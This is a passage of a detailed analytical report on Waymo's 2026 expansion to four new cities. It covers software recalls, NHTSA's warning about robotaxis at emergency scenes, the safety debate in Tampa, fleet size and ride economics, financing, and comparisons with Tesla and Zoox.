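The effect on the four new cities is small for now, because Waymo had offered freeway trips only in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). But San Diego falls under the state ban, and Waymo will have a harder time persuading California officials to allow freeway rides there.

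On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles across both generations of its system. (The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the June figure and probably a mix-up.) One recall was for the closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is staying off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already sent out an update for that.

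### NHTSA's warning about emergency scenes

Police hand signals were part of a wider complaint. On 8 July 2026, the day Waymo announced driverless operation in the four cities, NHTSA (2026) published a letter to every developer of driverless systems. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called a car that cannot interact safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public".

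Morrison wrote that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too unusual for designers to have planned for. He is right about city-wide taxi services. Seattle alone can have 800 emergency dispatches a day, a city official told Marketplace (2025), so a large fleet will keep encountering emergency scenes.

The letter told companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately. It said NHTSA would arrange meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not deal with serious safety concerns. Some coverage described the end of July as a deadline for finished repairs, which Morrison had not demanded. In Tampa, NewsRadio WFLA's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) said companies had to make the necessary changes by the end of the month.

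Morrison did not name Waymo, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggested that the details pointed to the company, as the operator of the largest American fleet. The warning and the expansion also came close together, and CBT News' *Waymo launching driverless rides in four new cities* reported both, along with Waymo's recalls.

It is unclear what Waymo told NHTSA at its meeting, though its software changes give a partial answer. The June update had already improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles inside construction zones, and the hand-signal recall in November dealt with officers directing traffic at junctions. Neither change would necessarily move a car that has stopped in front of an ambulance.

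Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that a human driver who impedes an emergency crew can be fined or jailed, while it was not clear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same thing. The agency is better equipped to handle a fleet-wide defect than a single incident. If it can show that a system fault causes the cars to block emergency crews, it can use the recall process.

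### The shooting in Austin

The best-known case happened in Austin in the spring of 2026, when a gunman killed three people and wounded more than a dozen outside a bar on Sixth Street. Several Waymos got in the way of the emergency response. One stopped sideways across the street, in the path of an ambulance, and onlookers yelled at it to move. A police officer tried to reach a person through the car's speaker system and eventually got in and moved it, Axios reported.

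The description of the scene comes from *Philadelphia should use the Waymo testing period to get this right*, an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer by Amy Witherite, a lawyer and traffic safety advocate. Witherite does not say how long the ambulance waited or whether the delay harmed anyone. She cites a federal count of at least six incidents nationwide in which emergency crews had to take control of a Waymo.

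The count of six, which is small for a company that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, includes only the times when somebody took over the car. It would leave out cases where an ambulance reversed and found another street, or a fire crew ran its hose around a stopped robotaxi.

A human driver in the same position would probably have seen the ambulance, heard the shouting and pulled onto the pavement. A Waymo may stop at an unfamiliar scene, and because its remote staff cannot steer it, someone may have to come and drive it.

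### What emergency crews are taught

Waymo gives emergency crews a written guide and offers them training. Crews learn how to reach Waymo's staff by phone or through the car, make sure the car is no longer driving itself, and get in and move it manually. Waymo's robotaxis are electric, so firefighters also need to know where the high-voltage parts are before they cut into one.

The arrangements in the four new cities vary with state law. California requires Waymo to give San Diego's emergency services a plan covering most of these points. Las Vegas crews have the 24-hour contact that Nevada requires, and Denver's crews worked with Waymo before the launch. It is unclear how many people in each city have taken the training, or whether Tampa's crews have practised on the vehicles that now carry passengers there.

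Training has limits. An officer who comes from a neighbouring town to help at a shooting may never have handled a Waymo, and even a trained officer has more urgent things to do. Witherite reasonably asks whether anyone has verified the training. She also asks whether crews are ready for a car that "will not pull over for a siren", but that overstates the problem with Waymo, whose cars have microphones to detect sirens.

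It would be better to keep the cars away from emergency scenes. In 2025, dispatchers in San Francisco and Phoenix emailed robotaxi companies the type and location of each emergency, and the companies were supposed to route their cars around it. Armand Shahbazian of Seattle's transport department told Marketplace that what happened next was "a little bit of a black box". California's new electronic orders to keep out of an area are a clear improvement, but an official still has to find time to send one, and in the first minutes of a shooting the cars may already be there.

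### Rare faults or late discoveries?

Waymo's defenders can point to how quickly it corrects mistakes. The company had the school-bus update in every affected car 18 days after approving it. A police campaign could not change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that fast.

The faults are also rare. If Waymo's cars passed 10,000 construction zones a day, they passed about 380,000 during the 38 days that included the 13 spring incidents, or roughly 29,000 for each wrong entry. The rate of wrong entries on freeways must be higher, because all 13 incidents happened there and many of the zones were presumably on city streets. Waymo has not published a separate figure for freeways.

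Witherite, by contrast, argues that this history shows companies confronting problems after deployment that they should have caught in testing. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, made a similar demand, "Prove it before you deploy it," after stalled Waymos helped bring the city's traffic to a standstill on 4 July.

Some faults will inevitably be discovered on public roads, because no test programme can include every combination of cones, trucks and police cars. Human drivers learn on public roads too. The school-bus fault is harder to excuse. Stopped school buses are a daily sight in American cities, and Waymo introduced the fault in an update that it had presumably tested. Checking that a new release still stops for a school bus, and stays stopped, seems like a basic requirement.

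Shared software can spread errors across a fleet as well as improvements. If one human driver misreads a closed ramp, the next may not. In Phoenix, five Waymos made that mistake on the same day, and in the Bay Area seven did. A fleet can repeat an error many times before engineers finish examining the first case, and a larger fleet will tend to repeat it more.

Waymo responds to faults quickly, but its updates did not reliably work on freeways. The company restricted freeway driving in April, resumed it, stopped in May and issued an update in June, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. NHTSA has yet to reach a decision on the school bus fault. Waymo has reduced its cars' exposure to floods but has not announced that they can now handle them. The critics therefore have the stronger case on repeated faults, even though the faults are rare and Waymo reports that most caused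 no injury. Waymo's willingness to withdraw from a type of road is reassuring, but when it did so in November, California had already ordered it to withdraw in the state.

Waymo's case for moving quickly in these four cities rests on its experience in others. Lessons from one city apply across the fleet, but so do faults, and a new city can add situations that didn't arise in the others.

### Why a crash rate misses a blocked ambulance

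An incident counts as a crash only if there is an impact, so Waymo's crash rate leaves out harm caused by delaying emergency vehicles. Suppose a Waymo stops across a street and delays an ambulance for three minutes on the way to a patient in cardiac arrest. The patient's death would not change the crash rate, although doctors commonly estimate that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent for each minute without defibrillation.

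Stopping when the software has low confidence can lower the crash rate, because a stationary car is less likely to run into something. But the same design that reduces injuries on ordinary streets may also leave cars blocking the way at a fire. Cars are most likely to stop at emergency scenes, where stopping does the most harm, because smoke, flares, people in the road and officers waving traffic the wrong way down a street all lower the software's confidence.

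These problems don't cancel out Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes. Even a few dozen blocked ambulances would have to cause a great deal of harm to outweigh hundreds of avoided injuries. But nobody can properly weigh one against the other, because there is no standard count of how often robotaxis delay emergency crews, for how long, or with what result for the patient. There is no comparable figure for human drivers either, since police don't write a report every time a driver is slow to pull over.

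Fire and ambulance services could collect the figures themselves by recording each delay, its length and the kind of vehicle responsible. San Diego's police can now issue notices for traffic violations, which could provide some of this information, but a car that obstructs an ambulance without breaking a specific law might not receive one.

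## The safety debate in Tampa

People in Tampa have argued about Waymo but can't vote on it, because Florida bars cities from making their own rules for driverless cars. The day after Waymo's July announcement, DeVine (2026) reported in *Waymo expansion* that the driverless rollout had set off a safety debate in the city. Much of that debate dates from the previous winter, when Waymo was still mapping the streets.

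### The city's officials

Mayor Jane Castor has backed Waymo from the start. In November 2025 she called transportation the city's "Achilles heel" and predicted that more automated vehicles would reduce congestion, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Waymo bringing self-driving car service to Tampa*. When public rides began, she called the service "effective – and exciting" in Waymo's launch post.

Her congestion claim is doubtful. A Waymo with one passenger takes up as much road as any other car with one passenger, and it drives around empty between trips. Waymos could reduce congestion if they prevented crashes that block lanes, but a few dozen cars will make little difference to Tampa's traffic either way.

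FOX 13's *Waymo rolls out driverless cars on Tampa streets* (2025) reported that the city council's chairman, Alan Clendenin, welcomed the company but pointed out that the state regulates these services. He had ridden in a Waymo for about 45 minutes on a business trip to Los Angeles.

Brandon Campbell, who runs Tampa's mobility department, said in late July that Waymo had shown the city its timelines and planned service area. He said he knew of no meetings between local leaders and Tesla, which had just launched its own robotaxis there. Both comments appear in Gomez's guide, *Driverless cars have touched down in Tampa. Here's what to know*. The city cannot require companies to meet with it or share their plans, so what it learns depends on how willing each company is to talk.

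Waymo trained Tampa and Hillsborough County emergency crews in February 2026, according to Muller (2026). City officials had earlier said the service would come "at no cost to the city", Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported. Although the city does not pay for the cars, it pays its police officers and firefighters while they train or deal with a stuck robotaxi.

### Are human drivers worse?

Supporters of driverless cars point first to the harm human drivers cause. Irv Slosberg, who chairs the road-safety group Dori Saves Lives, bases his campaign on the death of his daughter Dori in a traffic crash. In Waymo's post about its Tampa plans, he welcomed the company "as a partner in the fight to end traffic fatalities".

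Some people have driven very dangerously in Tampa. At about 2:00 a.m. one night in February 2014, someone drove a Ford Expedition south in the northbound lanes of Interstate 275 and hit a car carrying four University of South Florida students. All five people died, according to WUSF's *Two Wrong-Way Crashes Kill 11 in Florida, California* (2014). In September 2025, police stopped a wrong-way driver on Interstate 4 before anyone was seriously hurt and charged her with driving under the influence (City of Tampa, 2025).

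A Waymo has no human driver who could be drunk, which removes one common cause of such crashes. But both of these crashes happened on interstates, and Waymo has not offered freeway trips in Tampa. The service could have helped only by giving each driver another way home, if the trip was inside the service area. Two crashes are also too few to establish a crash rate for Tampa, and Waymo's safety analysis does not yet cover the city.

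Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, told Gomez that driverless cars improve with experience, while people tend to get worse as they grow complacent and older. Driverless cars do generally improve, though a software update caused Waymo's school-bus fault. Farrah's claim about people is too simple. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Muller that older drivers have slower reflexes than young ones but much better safety records, because judgement and experience matter too.

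Koopman was discussing the Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Koopman replied that a careful person would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. The car may have reacted better than a person would have from the same speed and position, even if a careful person would never have been in that situation.

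### The ride after the Buccaneers game

The best-known incident in Tampa happened within six weeks of the first public rides. A Waymo carrying University of Tampa students after a Buccaneers football game drove into oncoming traffic near Raymond James Stadium. Brisk (2026) reported it on 13 October in *University of Tampa students recall a Waymo ride gone wrong*. The passengers were confused and frustrated but apparently unhurt. The accompanying picture shows a man in the car looking at his phone as the car heads into the oncoming traffic.

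It is unclear why the car went the wrong way, how far it travelled, what the students did to stop it, or whether any official investigated. Police often direct traffic by hand after a big game, and they may send cars down lanes that normally run the other way. If the Waymo mishandled such a diversion, the fault may appear only around large events, but if it misread an ordinary street, the same thing could happen on any evening.

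Five weeks after the story appeared, Waymo filed its recall over cars that started moving despite police hand signals. The recall makes the stadium traffic a plausible explanation, but nothing links the students' ride to it.

A similar case happened in Inglewood, California, in June. A driver filmed a Waymo to the left of a double yellow line, facing oncoming vehicles in heavy World Cup traffic, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026). The Waymo then cut in front of him to return to its lane. Two incidents near big sports events suggest that event traffic deserves a closer look, but they are weak evidence that it causes these mistakes, since crowds also mean more people to film them.

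After an earlier complaint, a Waymo spokesperson told The Daily Dot that riders can always pause the trip and get out. One pull on the door handle unlocks the door and a second opens it. The company said the passengers in that case had pressed a button that made the car pull over beside a 30 mph road with a sidewalk.

Those controls suit a passenger who feels ill or wants to get out early. They help much less in a lane of oncoming traffic, where stopping may leave the car in the way and getting out could be more dangerous. Waymo's rules also forbid passengers from touching the driving controls. Miami New Times retold a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have spent 45 minutes stuck in a Waymo on a Florida highway ramp while other cars swerved around it. The rider, a licensed driver, offered to move the car, but Waymo refused, and state roadside workers said they were not legally allowed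 to drive it. A tow truck took it away. This is one anonymous person's account, though Waymo's refusal fits its rule on the controls.

Waymo had good reason for the rule, since passengers who grab the wheel would cause crashes. But it leaves passengers dependent on the software and, if that fails, on whoever comes to help. Under Florida's traffic code, the driving system, not the students, was the operator when the car drove on the wrong side of the road.

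Campbell had said the city would monitor reported crashes as it usually does. If the students' car hit nothing, that monitoring would have missed their ride, and Tampa would have learned about it from a radio station. On 14 October, the day after Brisk's story, Waymo opened the Tampa service to everyone. There seem to be no reports of another wrong-way ride in the city by early December, but a near miss becomes public only if somebody films it or complains.

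### Trusting an empty driver's seat

In November 2025, a Tampa Bay 28 reporter asked travellers at the city's airport whether they would ride in a driverless car. "Absolutely not," said Chris Farrell, who wanted to give the technology another ten years. Another traveller did not "trust the robots". Carol Howard liked the idea of having no driver. Jody Sacone, who lives in Austin and sees Waymos pass her home every day, said they occasionally got stuck when something odd happened downtown but were otherwise no problem.

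Tansel Yucelen, a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at the University of South Florida, offered an explanation for this unease. He told FOX 13 that without a driver, people have to shift their trust from a human they can see to a system they can't. An Uber passenger can notice that the driver is tired or looking at a phone, but a Waymo passenger has no way to check for the equivalent warning signs in the software.

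Yucelen does not oppose the service. In FOX 13's *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa*, he called the September launch a milestone for the whole country. He had earlier described Tampa as one of a small group of cities "effectively serving as test beds" for driverless cars.

The first riders enjoyed themselves. Paula Sofia Gomez, president of the Hispanic Professional Women's Association of Tampa Bay, told FOX 13 that the ride was smooth and that chatting to a friend had eased her nerves. Scott Young, board chair of Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, called it "very safe".

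A pleasant ride is almost no evidence about safety, though, because injury crashes are so rare. The human benchmark in Waymo's analysis is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one about every 265,000 miles. At that rate, someone who rode five miles every day would wait about 145 years for one, compared with about 800 years at Waymo's own rate of 0.67. Passengers can't detect that difference from their own rides, so neither Young's delight nor the distrust of the sceptics at the airport is much of a guide to the crash rate.

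### Blind, older and disabled riders

The accessibility argument is more convincing, because people can judge from experience whether they got where they wanted to go. Julia Cardenas, who is blind and leads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, said in Waymo's launch post that ordinary ride-hailing makes her anxious because she never knows whether a driver will turn her dog away. Driverless cars remove that risk. Drivers in the United States are already legally required to accept service dogs, but the law is little help to a passenger who has just been refused a ride.

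Waymo appeals to older people because they could stop driving without having to stay at home. Laura Streed of AARP Florida, which represents older Americans, said in the same post that Waymo would suit those who "don't want to drive anymore". Waymo chose both supporters. Their argument is still sound, but an account from a blind or elderly rider whose trip went badly would be useful.

On a test ride in Orlando, WKMG (2026) found that Waymo does not always stop at the exact kerb a rider wants. The rider chooses from the places the app offers and may have to walk to one. This is a minor nuisance for most people but a serious obstacle for someone who cannot see the car or walk far. A human driver can help such a passenger by getting out, calling their name and carrying a bag to the door.

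A blind passenger would also be at a disadvantage on a ride like the students'. Sighted passengers can see that the car is on the wrong side of the road and call for help, but a blind passenger might only hear horns.

Wheelchair users may gain the least. The Ojai's low step, flat floor and grab handle help people who can move from a wheelchair to a seat. People who have to stay in their chairs need a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair, and many need another person to fasten it. It is unclear whether riders in Tampa can order a vehicle with that equipment through Waymo. If they cannot, the service is accessible to only some disabled people.

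Teenagers are the latest group to gain access to Waymo's cars in Tampa, where its feature for teenage riders had arrived by 3 December, according to *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* (Jones, 2026). Parents may prefer a driverless car to a stranger at the wheel, but they also have reason to ask what a 15-year-old travelling alone would do if the car stopped on a highway ramp.

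### Heavy rain and hurricanes

In Gomez's article, Donald Slavik, a lawyer who sued Tesla over its Autopilot system, criticized Tesla's reliance on cameras by asking, "If there's a hurricane coming, what do you do?" Waymo's use of lidar and radar addresses part of that criticism, but the company still has no permanent fix for its cars' trouble with floods. Its Tampa service area includes waterfront places such as the Florida Aquarium.

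Waymo would most likely suspend service during a hurricane, as it has done in storms elsewhere. That would keep its cars out of the water, but it would also take away a ride when people needed to leave. Older residents who gave up their cars because of Waymo would be among the worst affected.

Even if the cars kept running, they would be poorly suited to an evacuation. They cannot carry anyone beyond a zone of about 50 square miles, and Waymo has suspended freeway driving nationwide. They could take people to a shelter or a bus stop inside the zone. But evacuation traffic can crawl for hours, and a robotaxi whose battery died would block the cars behind it. Gomez reports that Waymos in San Francisco had to be towed after their batteries died in a traffic jam.

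Tampa therefore needs to know when Waymo would suspend rides and where it would park its cars. Waymo could publish both before the next hurricane season begins in June, so that the city could plan buses for people who would lose their transport. Slavik's question about human judgement is harder to settle, because people also drive into floodwater.

### Drivers who compete for fares

Don Frazier, who works in the transport business, told Tampa Bay 28 that robotaxis would probably put him out of business "if everybody had that". The effect would depend on how widely they were used. In early 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 per car per day. At that rate, 50 cars in Tampa would provide about 950 rides a day. If a human driver makes 20 trips in a full day and each Waymo ride replaces one of them, those 50 cars would do the work of about 48 drivers.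 The actual loss should be smaller, because some riders would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

With 1,000 cars, the same calculation gives 950 drivers, and Frazier's fear looks much more reasonable. Waymo also creates jobs in cleaning, charging and repairing cars, but a driver who chooses his own hours may not want one of those jobs or be able to get one.

Waymo's prices may protect rideshare drivers from competition for a while. WKMG's reporter paid $11.80 for a Waymo in Orlando and $8.98 for an Uber back, so the robotaxi cost 31% more for a trip of about the same length. One pair of trips is weak evidence because fares change with demand, and these prices exclude any tip. If Waymo later undercuts Uber, drivers could earn less even on the trips they keep, because they would have to accept lower fares to compete.

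### What the polls can and cannot tell us

Jobs seem to worry the public more than safety does. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) describes a UC San Diego study that found this, with 85% of people saying driverless cars would mean unemployment for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. In Tampa, the reported debate has mostly been about safety, perhaps because reporters asked passengers more often than drivers.

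The 85% figure does not measure opposition to Waymo, because a person can expect drivers to lose work and still hail one. It also does not measure how many people in Tampa would be willing to ride, and there does not seem to be a published poll of residents on that question. Tens of thousands of people signed up before the launch, which shows real interest but not what everyone else thinks.

In Tampa's news coverage, people who had ridden in a Waymo were more positive about the cars than people who had not. But most early riders were volunteers or invited guests, so they probably liked the idea already. A study of whether riding changes minds would have to survey the same people before and after their first trip, including some who were reluctant to ride.

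## What the fleet costs and earns

Waymo aims to provide more than a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target, although the service is still growing quickly. Fares have to help pay for expensive cars, the staff who look after them and a lot of driving without passengers, and Waymo is not known to make a profit in any city.

### How many rides and how many cars

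| Date | Rides a week | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Over 100,000 | Waymo |
| 2025, average | About 290,000 | Waymo's total of 15 million rides for the year |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | Waymo |
| September 2026 | About 640,000 | An estimate from California's data |

Fortune (2024) reported the 2024 figure, and Waymo (2026) reported the one for February, when the company served six metropolitan areas. The February figure may have been low, since eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates* quotes an earlier letter from Tiger Global, a Waymo investor, that put weekly trips above 450,000.

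The best count for the autumn covers only California, where Waymo has to report its rides to the state. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was a record for the state and 50% more than a year earlier.

There does not seem to be a national figure for the same month, but mileage gives a way to estimate one. Waymo averaged 3.90 million rider-only miles a week nationwide in the second quarter, as Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports. Hubbard's figures imply about 2.17 million a week in California over the same months, which is 56% of the total. If California also had 56% of the rides in September, the national total was:

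357,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 640,000 rides a week

The estimate assumes that cars outside California carry as many riders per mile as those in California, and that California's share has not changed since the spring. Waymo has opened several cities since then, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. It is unlikely to be as high as the 4 million a month (over 900,000 a week) that Herger asked about in a September headline. To reach that, Waymo's cars outside California would each have to give more than 40 rides a day, while those in California give about 24.

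Fleet counts for July range from about 3,500 to 4,000, mainly because they measure different things. The lower number probably comes from Waymo's plan in May 2025, when it had over 1,500 cars and intended to build more than 2,000 others through 2026 (Waymo, 2025). CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026* added these up to 3,500. The May and June recalls, which covered 3,791 and 3,871 vehicles, are closer to a real count, though some of those vehicles may not have been carrying passengers.

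*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reprints Bloomberg's city-by-city figures, which fit the recall numbers well. They show more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin. With the smaller fleets, the total on 1 September was at least 3,600, plus dozens each in San Antonio and the newest cities. So "nearly 4,000" is a fair description of July, and 3,500 was out of date by then.

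### The target of one million rides

Early in 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, set a target of 1 million weekly trips by the end of the year, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. Waymo provided about 640,000 rides a week in September, so it would have to grow by more than half in three months to reach the target. Its September record in California was only 8% above the previous peak in April.

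The nationwide freeway pause in November, reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), made the target even harder to reach. After the previous pause began in May, Waymo's California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August before jumping in September. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Hubbard dates the resumption to the end of July, so riders probably got those routes back later. Summer demand may explain part of the dip.

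More cars would not automatically bring more rides. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare new areas, or that the partial return to freeways may have left the cars poorly distributed.

Waymo nevertheless plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 vehicles in October to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The recalls of 19 November covered 4,488 vehicles, so Waymo would need about 3,500 more in six weeks to meet the interim goal.

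The fleet is growing far more slowly than the 2027 goal of 20,000 vehicles requires. Between the recall filings of May and November, it grew by about 700 vehicles, or just over 100 a month. Reaching the goal would take more than 1,100 a month.

### What goes into the cost of a ride

Waymo has not published what a ride costs. The main parts are easy to list, though, and some of them can be estimated.

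The car and its sensors cost the same whether the car carries five passengers a day or 25. The interest on their purchase and the depot where the car parks are also fixed costs. Depot staff clean the car and plug it in, and it earns nothing while it charges. Insurance depends partly on how far the car drives and how often it crashes, but is simplest to treat as a daily cost.

Remote assistance probably adds little to the cost of a ride. In February, Waymo had about 70 people on duty at a time and provided some 57,000 rides a day. If each person cost $30 an hour, the bill would be $50,400 a day, or about 88 cents a ride. This estimate excludes the Event Response Team and the roadside crews.

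California's data also partly show how often remote staff help Waymo's cars, which the company would not tell Senator Markey. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter in which remote staff helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles. The count may leave out requests for help that a car sends while it keeps moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, so the number of stops grew in proportion to the miles driven, including miles that earned no fare.

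Empty miles nearly double the distance behind each ride. The average California passenger travelled 4.25 miles, but 47.9% of all the miles had no rider aboard:

4.25 ÷ (1 − 0.479) ≈ 8.2 miles driven per ride

In the second quarter the empty share was 41.1% and the figure was 6.7 miles.

### A worked example

The dollar amounts in this example are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow. Only the 8.2 miles per ride comes from Waymo's record.

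| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Car, sensors and fitting-out | $100,000 over five years, with no resale value | $55 a day |
| Interest | 9% on half the price, the average balance | $12 a day |
| Insurance | A flat rate | $20 a day |
| Cleaning | Half an hour of work | $15 a day |
| Depot and charging equipment | Shared by about 200 cars | $25 a day |
| Roadside and other local staff | Shared by about 200 cars | $23 a day |
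| Electricity, tyres, repairs and remote assistance | 30 cents a mile for 8.2 miles | About $2.50 a ride |

The daily costs add up to $150. If a car gives *n* rides a day, the cost of each is:

cost per ride = $150 / *n* + $2.50

| Rides per car per day | Estimated cost per ride |
|---|---|
| 10 | $17.50 |
| 15 | $12.50 |
| 20 | $10.00 |
| 25 | $8.50 |
| 30 | $7.50 |

If a car costs $150 a day, going from 10 rides a day to 20 saves $7.50 a ride, while going from 20 to 30 saves only $2.50. A new city with few customers has yet to make the first, larger saving. A car parked in Denver for a snowy day still costs most of the $150.

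In this example, an extra empty mile costs only 30 cents in electricity, wear and remote help. The larger loss is the time the car spends crossing town to a pickup instead of carrying a passenger.

The example leaves out engineering, mapping, head-office staff and the months of testing before a launch, so its estimate covers only the cost of running cars that already work in a city where the service is already open.

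### The Ojai and its Chinese body

Waymo cannot keep expanding with Jaguars, because it received its last delivery of them in early 2025. Their replacement, the Ojai, has fewer sensors and an interior that is quicker to clean. Waymo has not disclosed the Ojai's price. If the finished vehicle cost $50,000 instead of the assumed $100,000, the example's daily cost would fall by about $34, or $1.70 a ride at 20 rides a day.

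Tariffs, however, raise the price. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese-built electric cars to 100 percent in September 2024. If the bare van is worth $30,000 when it reaches port and Waymo pays the full rate, the duty is another $30,000, or about $20 a day with interest. That adds $1 to the cost of each ride at 20 rides a day and $2 at 10. Waymo could survive that, so the tariff is a smaller threat than a ban.

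A ban is possible because of rules the US Commerce Department finalized in January 2025 for connected cars, which exchange data with the outside world. The rules prohibit Chinese-linked communications and self-driving software from model year 2027, and Chinese-linked communications hardware from model year 2030. They also bar carmakers under Chinese control from selling new connected cars in the US, even cars they build there.

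Waymo responds that Zeekr supplies only a basic vehicle, without these systems. According to *Waymo says it will add 2,000 more robotaxis in 2026*, Waymo imports the vehicles to Arizona and adds the self-driving hardware and software at a plant in Mesa that it runs with the car-parts maker Magna. A finished car drives itself out of the plant and can be picking up passengers within 30 minutes.

This arrangement should help with the Commerce Department's rules, which cover electronics, software and who sells the finished car. It doesn't change the tariff, and it may not satisfy Congress. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, attacked Waymo for using Chinese vehicles at all. If Congress banned Chinese-built bodies, fitting the computers in Arizona would no longer be enough.

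The Hyundai IONIQ 5 is the better protection because Hyundai can build it in Georgia, which avoids both the tariff on Chinese cars and the argument about Zeekr. But Waymo does not yet seem to be running it without a specialist on board, so the expansion depends on the Ojai for at least the next few months. The Mesa plant is less likely to limit the expansion, because Waymo expects to fit out "tens of thousands" of cars a year there at full capacity.

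### Fares compared with Uber and Lyft

Waymo usually charges more than its human-driven competitors, though the gap has narrowed in San Francisco. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected these averages there:

| Period | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 |
| Around the end of 2025 | $19.69 | $17.47 | $15.47 |

Waymo's price premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13%, mostly because Uber's prices rose. Tipping an Uber driver can close much of the remaining gap. These figures are about a year old and come from Waymo's busiest market, so they are a poor guide to fares in Tampa or Denver.

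In the pair of Orlando trips from the Tampa debate, Waymo charged $11.80 and Uber charged $8.98. A car in the worked example would cover its costs with about 16 rides a day at Waymo's fare, but would need 23 at Uber's. If Waymo undercut Uber to attract riders in a new city, it would therefore lose money until its cars were busy.

### Investors, lenders and losses

Alphabet is evidently willing to fund Waymo, and it has the money. In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new cash. Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Dragoneer led the round, but Alphabet was to put in $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). If so, outside investors supplied less than a fifth of the total. The valuation is better evidence of Alphabet's commitment than of what the wider market would pay for Waymo.

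In October, Waymo took on its first debt, a $5 billion loan from a group led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The interest rate is reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *'Complement our equity financing with debt'*). That margin alone costs more than $260 million a year.

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately but includes them in Other Bets, its segment for businesses outside Google. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the segment had $372 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet can afford this loss, as its operating income for the quarter was $40.6 billion.

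Waymo accounts for only part of those figures. It gave roughly 7.3 million rides that quarter, estimated by the same method as before. At $15 to $20 each, those rides would have brought in $110 million to $146 million, well under half the segment's revenue. That revenue grew only 8% in a year when Waymo's California rides grew 53%, so some other business in the segment probably earned less.

If Waymo accounted for the segment's whole loss, it would be losing about $280 a ride. Cleaning, charging and replacing worn-out cars cannot cost that much, so most of the money must go to engineering, new cities and the segment's other companies. Adding the planned 16,000 cars at the assumed $100,000 each would cost $1.6 billion, less than the segment lost in three months.

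### Does any city make money?

Waymo has not published a profit or loss for any city. A source told the credit news service Octus that the company as a whole was still "EBITDA-negative" when it sought its loan, meaning it lost money even before counting interest, tax and the falling value of its cars.

San Francisco is the most likely exception. At California's rate of about 24 rides per car per day, the cost in the worked example is about $8.75 a ride, and Obi's average fare in San Francisco was more than twice that. Fares in a city like this could well cover its running costs and contribute something towards engineering. But the example's costs are guesses, and the figure of 24 rides relies on an approximate count of the fleet.

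The four new cities are almost certainly losing money. The example spreads the cost of the depot and local staff over 200 cars, at $48 per car per day. With only 50 cars, each car's share rises to $192, and a ride costs about $17 instead of $10, even if every car gives 20 rides a day. Nevada would let Waymo spread these costs over up to 1,000 cars around Las Vegas, but Waymo still has to find enough riders to keep the extra cars busy.

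## Waymo compared with Tesla and Zoox

The four launches extended Waymo's lead in the number of cities it serves. They added much less to its lead in miles driven, because each new city started with only a few dozen cars. Waymo arrived second in Tampa, where Tesla had opened in July, and in Las Vegas, where Zoox had been carrying the public for a year.

### How big the three services are

Tesla's first robotaxis carried a "safety monitor", an employee ready to step in. Tesla calls driving without one "unsupervised". Where possible, the table counts only driving with nobody at the wheel.

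| Measure | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with public riders | 15 in September | 7 in October | 4 by August |
| Vehicles | 4,488 in November | Over 1,300 in December | About 100 in March |
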